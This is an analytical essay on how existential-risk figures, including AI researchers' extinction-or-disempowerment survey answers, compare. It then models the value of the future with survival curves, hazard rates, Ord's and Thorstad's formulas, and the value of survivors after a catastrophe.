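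Surveys of AI researchers are harder to classify because their best-known question asks about two events at once. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. The 2023 results were still the latest published in October 2025, when AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed the 2024 survey's results as "coming soon".

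The answers can't be split into separate probabilities for the two outcomes. A researcher who says 5 percent may be thinking entirely of extinction, or entirely of a world in which people live on without any power over their future. If the answers are coherent, we can conclude only that the same respondents' median for extinction alone would be no higher than 5 percent.

The joint event also differs from existential catastrophe. Machines that ran the world well could permanently disempower humanity, and some people would call that a good future. A small group of humans using AI to permanently subjugate everyone else is a standard example of an existential catastrophe, but it isn't obvious that the *species* would have lost its power. The word "severe" helps a little, but each respondent still has to decide which cases count.

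AI Impacts also asked the joint question with a limit of 100 years, and separately asked how good or bad the results would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. On the separate question, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the survey team's comparison with the joint questions, on which between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance. The results are similar even though the questions covered different events and rested on different assumptions. Perhaps many respondents were expressing a general level of worry and not paying close attention to the wording.

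Other people's reports of the results leave out much of the wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean answer to the 100-year version, 14.4 percent, as "extinction risk", dropping disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* keeps disempowerment but puts it in brackets after extinction. IFLScience makes a different mistake by calling the 5 percent median a mean. The true mean is about three times as high.

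Lists of "p(doom)", slang for the probability of doom from AI, are even looser. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents one such list as estimates of human extinction, but its footnote defines p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts figures from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio under the heading of extinction risk, though it later notes that definitions of doom vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the original remarks, which are much vaguer. Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Bengio gave a 20 percent chance that it "turns out catastrophic". Neither man mentions extinction or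 permanence in these remarks.

### Which figures can be compared

Two newer studies reuse the joint question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers. Because the question was the same, the 10 percent can be compared with the human researchers' answers, though the title's "existential risk" is looser than the question. The models may add little as forecasters, since they learn from human writing, which includes many human estimates.

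*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard before the event. This figure is less directly comparable with the researchers' 16.2 percent. The organisers had added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded", and the audience chose from ranges of probability, whereas the researchers had written in their own numbers. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, more than two years after the original survey.

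In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25 percent for a similar joint event by 2100. The question they answered did not restrict the cause to AI.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, from any cause | By 2100 | Median 1% (superforecasters), 6% (experts) |
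| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | No limit | 10% |

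The fairest comparison in the table is between the language models and the AI researchers in the first of their two rows. Ord's estimate and the summit attendees' are less comparable. Both cover all causes and include futures with survivors, but "disempowerment" leaves out some of Ord's catastrophes, such as a collapse caused by environmental ruin, and the summit attracted people who were already worried. The tournament's figures can be compared with other forecasts of extinction by 2100 that treat a tiny group of survivors the same way.

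### Reading a figure for risk

Readers can tell which event an estimate covers by finding the question the forecaster actually answered, because a headline or a table of other people's estimates may have renamed the event. Estimates also differ in the causes they include, and the risk from AI is only part of the risk from all causes. Some estimates also assume that a particular technology arrives or that nobody does more to prevent the disaster.

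If an event has probability p of happening within T years of the forecast date, the equivalent constant yearly rate is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* cites a 2008 survey estimate of a 19 percent chance of extinction before 2100, which is 0.23 percent a year over the 92 years from 2008. The paper's highest figure for extinction, 0.26 percent a year, is what the same 19 percent gives over the 80 years from 2020. A probability with no deadline, like the AI researchers' 5 percent, can't be converted to a yearly rate.

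The last step is to consider what happens to any survivors. Extinction leaves none, unless the definition allows for a remnant, but an existential catastrophe may leave billions, and the estimate doesn't cover how they live or for how long. If the question combined extinction with another outcome, the estimate can be split between the two in several ways to check whether the conclusion changes. For the AI researchers' median of 5 percent, that means trying extinction risks from zero to the full 5 percent and counting the rest as outcomes with survivors.

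## How a survival curve values the future

A survival curve covers the whole future, while an estimate of this century's risk does not specify when the catastrophe would strike or how dangerous later centuries will be. The curve is easiest to build when extinction is the only catastrophe and nothing of value follows it. Humanity's existence and its potential then end at the same moment, so one curve can represent both.

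### Survival and hazard

Let T be the time at which the catastrophe strikes, which nobody knows in advance. The survival curve is

S(t) = Pr(T > t),

the probability that humanity, and with it its potential, lasts beyond time t. The curve starts at 1 and can never rise, because humanity can't reach a later year without living through the earlier ones.

The hazard rate is the speed at which the curve is falling, as a proportion of its height at that time:

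h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t),

where S′(t) is the slope. Dividing by S(t) leaves out the histories in which humanity has already gone. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century. The chance that extinction comes in the tenth century is only 2.7 percent, mainly because humanity will probably be extinct before then. But anyone alive when the tenth century begins faces a 20 percent risk, just as people do today.

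To get from the hazard rate back to the curve, note that −S′(t)/S(t) is the rate at which −ln S(t) grows. Adding up the hazard from now until t therefore gives −ln S(t), and so

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The integral is the cumulative risk. It isn't a probability and can be greater than 1. At 20 percent a century, the hazard rate is about 0.00223 a year. Cumulative risk reaches 2.23 after a thousand years, which leaves an 11 percent chance of survival.

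The area under the survival curve is humanity's life expectancy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether humanity lasts exactly 100 years or exactly 300, so its life expectancy is 200 years. The curve stays at 1 for the first century and at ½ for the next two, so the area under it is 100 + ½ × 200 = 200. The two figures match because each year adds to life expectancy in proportion to the chance that humanity lives through it, and that chance is the height of the curve.

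With a constant hazard rate h, the area under the survival curve, which is humanity's life expectancy, is 1/h. A risk of 20 percent a century gives a life expectancy of 448 years. Humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 311 years, but a few very long histories raise the average. If humanity had already survived for a thousand years under this risk, it could still expect 448 more.

### Continuing risks and one-off risks

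Actuaries draw survival curves for people. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), a note he first wrote as an internal paper at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tries the same methods on humanity. Sandberg concluded that nobody knows enough to fill in a sensible mortality table, but he found some general lessons about which risks to reduce and when.

In his simplest model, disasters strike at an average rate λ, and a proportion p of them kill everyone. After any other disaster, the survivors repopulate before the next one. The hazard rate is then pλ, and the survival curve is exp(−pλt). If disasters came once every thousand years and one in a hundred killed everyone, the hazard would be 1 in 100,000 a year. A slower recovery would leave people vulnerable to smaller disasters for a while, which would raise the hazard slightly, but over long periods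 the curve would have the same shape.

Sandberg calls this kind of ongoing danger, such as that from asteroids or supernovas, a "state risk". A constant state risk gives a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, and a higher hazard rate makes the line steeper. Reducing the risk makes the line less steep from then on, so the same reduction helps more if it comes earlier. If the risk is 20 percent a century, humanity has an 11 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Halving the risk now would raise that chance to 35 percent, but halving it in 500 years would raise it only to 19 percent.

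A "transition risk" is one that humanity faces once, for example when it first builds a dangerous technology. It makes the curve drop immediately to a fraction w of its previous height. Suppose the transition has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, so w is 0.8, and the state risk is 1 percent a century before and after it. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 29 percent whether the transition comes in the first century or the fiftieth. If it never comes, the chance is 37 percent. Sandberg concludes that people may want to postpone such a transition indefinitely.

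The advice changes if the transition makes the world safer. Suppose the transition still carries a 20 percent risk of extinction but lowers the state risk from 10 percent a century to 1 percent. Humanity then has a 72 percent chance of lasting a thousand years if it goes through the transition now, 45 percent if it waits 500 years, and 35 percent if it never does. Waiting could still be right if it made the transition itself safer.

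Other species offer some evidence about the shape of the curve. Sandberg cites the biologist Leigh van Valen, who found roughly constant extinction rates within families of organisms. A different analysis of foraminifera, tiny shelled sea creatures, estimates that the risk rises with a species' age, from 0.08 per million years at one million years to 0.17 at 40 million. These patterns are poor guides to humanity's future, since no other species invents new ways to destroy itself or to prevent its own destruction.

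### When humanity could survive for ever

The probability of surviving for ever is exp(−∫₀^∞ h(t) dt), which is greater than zero only if cumulative risk over all time is finite (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). Any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, makes cumulative risk infinite and eventual catastrophe certain.

A falling hazard rate may not be enough either. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every century. Cumulative risk levels off at 1.44, so humanity has a 24 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Now suppose the hazard is 1/(100 + t) instead. It also starts at 1 percent a year and is also half as high after a century, but from then on it falls more slowly. The survival curve is

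S(t) = 100/(100 + t),

which sinks towards zero. Humanity has a 9 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a million, and no chance of lasting for ever.

Ord's term "existential security" is looser. *What is existential security?* explains that humanity has it if existential risk either keeps trending downwards or is extremely low and roughly stable. Neither condition guarantees a positive chance of surviving for ever. If the risk stayed at one in a million a year, humanity could expect to last a million years but would have almost no chance of lasting a billion. That might be enough security if physics makes survival impossible before then.

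Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider only catastrophes that people cause, so even in the futures they treat as safe, humanity eventually dies out from natural causes. They cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

They mainly ask whether faster technological progress makes a human-made catastrophe more likely. In their first model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If a dangerous stage lasts a century, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and complete safety follows, the chance of getting through is 82 percent. If humanity develops twice as fast, it spends only 50 years in danger and the chance rises to 90 percent. If safety never comes, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace.

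This result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. Faster progress in everything else can then turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. They also consider a series of inventions that each carry a one-off risk. Developing them sooner may leave the total risk unchanged, while stopping development would avoid the later risks.

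### From survival to value

Because nothing follows the catastrophe, humanity realises the value v(t) at time t only if it has survived until then, which has probability S(t). The expected value of the future is therefore

EV = ∫₀^∞ S(t)v(t) dt.

Here v(t) is the trajectory given that the catastrophe has not yet happened. If that trajectory is uncertain, v(t) is its average over the histories in which humanity is still alive. Including zeros for the extinct histories in this average would make the formula count the risk twice.

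The survival curve gives later years less weight, much as a discount rate does, but only because humanity may not reach them. The hazard rate can vary over time and depend on what people do, so the weights don't have to shrink by a fixed percentage each year.

If value stays at v a year and the hazard rate stays at h, the expected value of the future is v/h. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the future is worth 448 years like the present one.

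In a version that counts in centuries, which the philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, each century has value v and carries a risk r. He assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is 4v when r is 20 percent and 999v when r is 0.1 percent. The first figure is lower than 448 years because Thorstad counts no value from a century in which the catastrophe strikes, whereas the continuous formula counts the years before it.

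His surprising result concerns an action that lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. Humanity would gain fr in survival probability. If it gets through the century, it has that century's value plus a future worth 4v again, or 5v in all. In general this total is v/r. The action is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20 percent risk and halving a 2 percent risk both gain half a century's worth of value. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century's worth. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also leaves the people saved with a shorter future.

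Pessimism looks even worse when we compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, because a one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent.

Thorstad uses these results against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. They could answer that the future will be better than the present. Suppose the nth century, counting this one as the first, is worth n² times as much as this one. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth nearly 50,000v if the risk is otherwise constant at 0.2 percent a century. At 20 percent a century, the same cut is worth only 4.5v, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to see much of that growth.

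Protection is also worth more if it lasts longer. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth about 0.56v if the cut is permanent, compared with 0.1v if it lasts one century. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which covers 20 combinations of risk and growth, also finds that the value depends heavily on how long the protection lasts, with diminishing returns.

### A temporary period of high risk

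Many people who think the risk is high also expect it to fall. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control the danger, and it will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, r_l. The survival curve is steep at first and nearly flat afterwards, and the expected value of the future is

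[1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

If the risk is 20 percent for one century and 0.1 percent a century after that, the future is worth about 800v, or 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Nearly all of this value comes from the low-risk centuries.

The value of cutting this century's risk by 10 percent rises in the same proportion, from 0.1v to 20v. That value falls quickly if the danger lasts longer or the later period is less safe. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a perilous period with a risk of 20 percent per century, with results in multiples of v.

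| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

So reducing a high risk this century can be enormously valuable, but only if the danger is brief and the period after it is very safe. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might be true. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The argument requires governments to act on those preferences reasonably well. Rethink Priorities also considers a future with several perilous periods separated by calmer ones, in which humanity would face more dangers after surviving this one.

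### Ord's shortcut

Ord's near-term model puts all the risk at the beginning. The survival curve drops at once to p, the chance of surviving that risk, and stays there until humanity's future ends at τ. Since S(t) equals p throughout, the expected value is p times the area under the trajectory, or pv̄τ. Ord regards the model as fairly accurate if the period of near-term risk is shorter than 1 percent of τ.

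Now suppose an action multiplies the chance of survival by γp, which is 1.0125 in Ord's example of a rise from 80 percent to 81. The expected value becomes γp × pv̄τ, which is a gain of (γp − 1)pv̄τ. Ord writes the gain without the p:

δV = (γp − 1)v̄τ.

If the good future is worth 100, its expected value rises from 80 to 81, a gain of 1, whereas the shortcut gives 1.25. He can leave out p because he is comparing ways of improving the future, and the initial risk reduces the value of all of them by the same proportion.

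One of these is what Ord calls an "enhancement", which multiplies the value of every future moment by the same factor. An enhancement of 1.0125 would raise the value of the good future from 100 to 101.25. Humanity has an 80 percent chance of reaching that future, so the expected gain is again 1. The two changes produce the same gain because the integral multiplies S(t) by v(t), so raising either one by 1.25 percent raises the product by 1.25 percent.

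But an improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If people would have made it a century later anyway, it adds value for only that century. Reducing existential risk meets this condition more easily because an existential catastrophe is, by definition, irreversible or nearly so.

Speeding up progress compares poorly with improving humanity's chance of survival. If humanity's end date is fixed, bringing all progress forward by a year in effect replaces one year at today's level of value with one at the final level. For a million-year future in which value stays on a high plateau most of the time, Ord finds this about as good as improving the chance of near-term survival by one part in a million. He thinks improving survival by that much is much easier than bringing all progress forward by a year.

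Ord's shortcut and Thorstad's result agree, even though the shortcut values a percentage point of survival as a share of humanity's entire future and Thorstad's result values it at a twentieth of a century. In Thorstad's simple model, the whole future has an expected value of 4v, and 1.25 percent of 4v is 0.05v. Ord and Thorstad disagree about how long the future will be if humanity survives this century, which the shortcut takes as given.

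### Raising the curve or lengthening the future

In the 2023 exchange, MacAskill observed that V = v̄τ suggests two ways to improve the future, raising v̄ and increasing τ. Ord replied that he saw reducing existential risk as making it less likely that the future ends now or at some later point, which to him was not quite the same as increasing τ. He had added a survival curve in unpublished extensions of his model, and he thought of reducing existential risk as raising that curve.

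Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of lasting a million years and otherwise goes extinct now. Its life expectancy is 800,000 years. Raising the chance to 81 percent would add 10,000 years to that expectancy, and so would adding 12,500 years to the end of every history in which humanity survives. If every year has the same value, the two changes are equally good. But if the last years have a value close to zero, adding more of them achieves almost nothing, whereas the extra percentage point adds a chance of the whole million years, including the best ones.

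Ord has since published part of this extension. In May 2024, Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, gave the expected value of the future as

EV = ∫₀^∞ S(t)d(t)n(t)u(t) dt,

where n(t) is the number of people, u(t) is the wellbeing of a representative person and d(t) is a discount factor for readers who want one. On the total view and without discounting, n(t)u(t) is v(t) and this is the same integral as before. He doesn't appear to have published a fuller treatment as of October 2026.

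He uses the formula to study a gamble suggested by Charles Jones's economic model of advanced AI. A new technology would multiply everyone's wellbeing by k forever, but humanity would survive its development only with probability s. Developing it has sk times the expected value of not developing it, so the gamble breaks even at s = 1/k. Discounting, population growth and later extinction risk cancel out, provided the choice doesn't change them.

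If the technology made life ten times better, the rule would permit a 90 percent risk of extinction, which Ord finds disconcerting. He points out that there may be safer ways to get the same technology, such as by developing it more slowly. The condition about later risk is also demanding. If later risk is a constant hazard rate and the technology halves it, the survivors' future lasts twice as long on average, and the break-even chance of survival falls from 1/k to 1/(2k).

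### Infinite expected values

The integral can be infinite, as it is for the earlier curve S(t) = 100/(100 + t) if every year has the same value. The catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, so every possible history is finite. But the area under the curve is 921 years up to year one million and 1,612 years up to year one billion, and it grows without limit, so humanity's life expectancy is infinite.

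The same happens if humanity has any chance of surviving forever at a constant positive value. It can also happen when the hazard rate never falls, if value grows quickly enough. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year and value grows by 1 percent a year, each year adds more to the expected value than the year before.

An infinite total makes Ord's comparison useless, because infinity multiplied by 1.0125 is still infinity. Considering only futures of finite length avoids the problem for any single trajectory, but it returns when we average over trajectories with no upper limit on their length. Ord is optimistic that hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, could solve some of these cases. Setting a latest possible date makes the total finite, but the answer may then depend on the date.

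It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 of Rethink Priorities' scenarios. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, Thorstad accepts that eliminating existential risk in every future century would have infinite value in his model, but he knows of no proposal that could do this.

### Actions that change both curves

Ord's shortcut changes only S(t), but many real policies also change v(t), because reducing risk often means giving up something of value. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model, society chooses how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate. If value and the hazard rate are constant, the expected value of the future is v/h. Permanently giving up 10 percent of value to cut the hazard rate by 20 percent raises expected value by 12.5 percent, since 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If the same sacrifice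 cuts the hazard rate by only 5 percent, expected value falls by about 5 percent.

The trajectory can also change when nobody gives anything up, because v(t) is an average over the histories in which humanity survives. Suppose humanity is equally likely to govern itself well or badly. If it governs itself well, it is sure to survive and its future is worth 100. If it governs itself badly, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving, and its future is worth 20 if it does. The overall chance of survival is 75 percent, and the average value given survival is about 73.

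Suppose a better defence against pandemics ensures that the badly governed humanity survives too. The chance of survival rises by a third, so the shortcut would also raise the expected value by a third, from 55 to 73. The true expected value is only 60, because each future the defence saves is worth 20.

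## When value continues after the catastrophe

The integral of S(t)v(t) gives the whole expected value of the future only if nothing of value follows the catastrophe. But a collapsed civilisation or a permanent tyranny may last a very long time, and the lives lived in it have some value, good or bad. To cover these cases, S(t) must be the probability that humanity's potential is still intact at time t, not just that people are still alive, and the formula needs a second term for the value of whatever follows the loss of that potential.

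### Adding the aftermath

Let W(t) be the expected value of everything that follows a catastrophe at time t. Ord hasn't published a formula that includes W(t), but the missing term is easy to derive.

Take a short stretch of time, Δt, beginning at t. For the catastrophe to strike during it, humanity's potential must have lasted until t, which has probability S(t). Humanity must then lose it within Δt, which has a probability of about h(t)Δt. The chance of both is h(t)S(t)Δt, and in that case the rest of the future is worth W(t). Adding up over all times gives

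EV = ∫₀^∞ S(t)v(t) dt + ∫₀^∞ h(t)S(t)W(t) dt.

The weight h(t)S(t) comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out the same relations between survival and hazard, but its survival curve always falls to zero in the end. Humanity might have some chance of never losing its potential, in which case the weights add up to less than 1 because some histories have no aftermath.

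Suppose a good future lasts 1,000 years and is worth 1 unit a year. There is a 10 percent chance that humanity loses its potential in year 100, leaving an aftermath worth 30 units, and another 10 percent chance that it does so in year 300, leaving an aftermath worth 10. The survival curve stands at 1 for the first 100 years, at 0.9 for the next 200 and at 0.8 for the last 700. The expected value is

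100 + 0.9 × 200 + 0.8 × 700 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 844.

The area under the survival curve accounts for 840 of this, and the two aftermaths add 4. For the aftermaths, we in effect multiply each drop in the curve by the value of what follows it.

The average that defines v(t) now has to leave out every history in which humanity has lost its potential, even if people are still alive. Otherwise the survivors of a collapse would be counted twice. A disaster from which humanity fully recovers lowers v(t) for a while but doesn't change S(t). W(t) has to include the value of any slim chance of escape, because the survival curve can't rise again if the escape succeeds. For example, a dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of giving way to a future worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing, has a W of 1.

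W(t) is also an average over different kinds of catastrophe. If the 20% risk consists of an 8% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 12% chance of a collapse worth 5, then W is 0.6 × 5 = 3. With a good future worth 100, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 3 = 80.6.

### Ord's reason for leaving it out

In the 2023 exchange, Ord agreed that his framework is slightly cleaner for extinction, where the curve stops. He thought it could also handle other existential catastrophes, because the curve that continues after them usually encloses only a small area. But he accepted that a vastly negative future is a challenge for the model.

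A footnote in his chapter says how much difference the small area makes. If a tenth of V remained, Ord writes, the true value of reducing existential risk would be 10 percent smaller than his approximation. Let V be 100 and W be 10, and raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 percent to 81:

0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 82

0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 10 = 82.9

Moving one percentage point of probability from a future worth 10 to a future worth 100, a difference of 90, gains 0.9, compared with 1 if nothing follows the catastrophe. In general, raising the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by Δp gains Δp(V − W), where V is the value of the future without the catastrophe and W is the value of the future after it. A better aftermath therefore raises the expected value of the future but reduces the value of protecting it, because humanity has less to lose.

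Reducing risk also no longer gains quite as much as enhancing the good future. A 1.25 percent enhancement still gains 1, but the extra percentage point of survival now gains 0.9.

Another way to deal with W is to move the zero point. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) measures expected value from a baseline in which catastrophe is certain. If W is 10, the catastrophe is then worth 0, the good future is worth 90, and reducing the risk by one percentage point is again worth 0.9. This removes the need to estimate W separately, as long as people's actions don't change it.

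The article splits the benefit of an action into an "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and a "trajectory impact", which comes from changing the value of the future if there isn't one. If the action can also change W, the benefit has a further part. Suppose it changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, the value of the good future from V₀ to V₁ and the value of the aftermath from W₀ to W₁. The total benefit is

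(p₁ − p₀)(V₀ − W₀) + p₁(V₁ − V₀) + (1 − p₁)(W₁ − W₀).

The last part is the chance that the catastrophe happens anyway, multiplied by the improvement in what follows. Ord's approximation sets it to zero.

### How the definition limits W

Ord can say that the area is usually small mainly because of how he defines an existential catastrophe. Collapses and tyrannies in general don't guarantee that little of value will follow. If the survivors of a collapse built a permanent society half as good as the one they might have had, he wouldn't count the collapse as an existential catastrophe. Their society would be one of the possible futures that v(t) averages over.

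How small W has to be depends on how much of the future's value an event must destroy to meet the definition. If half is enough, as Greaves would allow, W could be almost 50. The extra percentage point of survival would then be worth only a little over 0.5, and Ord's approximation would overstate it by a factor of nearly two. Greaves's preferred threshold of 90 percent is slightly stricter than Ord's tenth, because it applies to the expected value just before the event. With a W of 10, expected value falls from 82 to 10. That loss of 72 is less than 90 percent of 82, which is 73.8, so W would have to be below about 8.2 for the catastrophe to qualify.

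An error of a tenth doesn't matter for the comparisons Ord makes in his chapter. In a million-year future, it would change the improvement in survival that matches a one-year advance in progress from 1 part in a million to 1.1 parts in a million. Nobody can estimate effects on survival or progress that precisely. Ord thinks the future could be a billion or more times as long as the present century, and that the average century could be better than this one by a factor as large. With that much uncertainty, the aftermath of an ordinary collapse can't change whether improving survival or advancing progress comes out ahead unless the two were already almost tied.

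This limit works only from above, since nothing in the definition stops W from being far below zero.

### When the approximation misleads

A small W matters more when all the options concern catastrophes. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. One would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, and the other would cut the risk of a permanent collapse, with an aftermath worth 10 out of 100, by 1.05 points. The foundation should choose the project against extinction. Preventing the collapse saves only 90% as much value as preventing extinction, so the project against collapse gains 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, compared with 1 for the project against extinction. If both aftermaths counted as zero, the project against collapse would look better, by 1.05 to 1.

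Under Ord's limit of a tenth, a reversal like this can happen only when the two projects are close in value, but under Greaves's lower threshold it can happen more easily. If the collapse leaves 49 of 100 units of value, cutting its risk by 1.9 points gains 0.97 units, less than the 1 unit gained by cutting the risk of extinction by 1 point. If one of the catastrophes is worse than extinction, the approximation can be wrong by any amount.

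Other projects improve the aftermath without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose again that a collapse accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points of risk, and that people bury seeds, tools and medical books. These would let the survivors live longer and healthier lives but wouldn't help them rebuild civilisation. If the supplies raise the value of the aftermath from 4 to 8, the expected gain is 0.12 × 4 = 0.48. Cutting extinction risk by about half a percentage point would do as much good. Ord's approximation assigns the supplies no value, however small W is.

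The same is true of the refuges that halve the risk of extinction but whose occupants never rebuild. These refuges shift 4 percentage points of probability from extinction to collapse. If the collapse is worth 8, that raises expected value by 0.32.

A small improvement can also look large if it moves a catastrophe across the threshold. Suppose better supplies would raise the value of the collapse from 9 to 11, and that an existential catastrophe can leave at most a tenth of V. With the better supplies, the collapse would no longer count as an existential catastrophe. Total existential risk would fall from 20 percent to 8, but expected value would rise by only 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. A forecaster who multiplied the new 92 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by 100 would report a gain of 12, which is fifty times too much. The forecaster would be valuing every future without an existential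 catastrophe at 100, although that group now includes the collapse and its average value is about 88. The full formula gives a gain of 0.24 however the collapse is classified.

### Thorstad on catastrophes that leave survivors

Thorstad's 2022 working paper assumes that every catastrophe is an extinction. In a footnote, he says he won't examine what happens without this assumption. He expects that many natural ways of dropping it would have interesting consequences, but wouldn't make reducing existential risk more important. The footnote reappears in *High risk, low reward*.

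In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) gives his reasons for keeping the assumption that no value follows an existential catastrophe. Many of the estimates he criticises make the same assumption, and he wants to avoid accusations of tampering with the model. On many views, what follows a catastrophe with survivors may be worth comparatively little. Including that value would also complicate the mathematics. He invites readers who dislike the assumption to treat his conclusions as applying only to extinction risk.

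He doesn't derive the claim in the footnote, but it is easy to check in the simplest case. Let each century be worth v and carry a risk r, and let every catastrophe, whenever it comes, leave an aftermath worth W. The expected value of the future is now

v(1 − r)/r + W.

The full W appears because a constant risk makes a catastrophe certain sooner or later. If humanity gets through this century, the total value, including this century's, is v/r + W. If it doesn't, the total is W. The difference is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by fr, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv, the same as before. Preventing this century's catastrophe gains all the good centuries until the next one, but it only delays the aftermath, whose value doesn't change.

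In Ord's near-term model W doesn't cancel, because if humanity gets through the initial danger, it never experiences the aftermath. Most pictures of the future lie between this model and Thorstad's. If humanity has a chance q of avoiding catastrophe forever once it has survived this century, preventing a catastrophe now means losing an expected qW of value from the aftermath. Setting q to 0 gives Thorstad's result, and setting it to 1 gives the reduction in Ord's footnote. As long as W is positive and constant, Thorstad is right that counting the survivors either lowers the value of reducing risk or leaves it unchanged.

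It could raise that value if later catastrophes left better aftermaths. Suppose each century of delay adds 0.05v to W, perhaps because richer societies leave more behind for their survivors. At a risk of 20 percent a century, preventing a catastrophe delays the next one by five centuries on average, which adds 0.25v. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk prevents a catastrophe with probability 0.02, so the cut is worth 0.105v instead of 0.1v. This exception is minor, and it couldn't last if v stayed constant, because W would eventually grow too large for the event to count as an existential catastrophe. A negative W is a more serious exception if humanity has a real chance of avoiding the catastrophe forever.

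Thorstad's suggestion that the aftermath may be comparatively small is harder to defend, given his other assumptions. In one of his examples, ten billion people live on Earth for up to a million years. Without risk, this gives 10¹⁶ years of human life. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the expected total is only about 4 × 10¹². If a collapse left five million people living as foragers for a million years, their lives would add up to 5 × 10¹² years. This is 0.05 percent of the risk-free future, but it is more than the expected future of the civilisation that collapsed.

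If those lives were as good as anyone else's, and every catastrophe were a collapse of this kind, the collapse wouldn't pass Greaves's test even with a threshold of 50 percent. It would destroy 4 × 10¹² of the roughly 9 × 10¹² life-years expected just before it, or 44 percent. Ord can regard the same collapse as leaving almost nothing because he expects a very long future if humanity survives the present dangers. Someone who expects high risk in every century can't simply use the same argument, because a poor but durable remnant may make up most of the future they expect for humanity.

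### Whose value the curve counts

W could be above zero even after human extinction, because animals would probably survive many of the disasters that killed every human, and their lives have value too. In the 2023 exchange, a commenter asked Ord why his trajectory should be that of humanity and not of all sentient beings.

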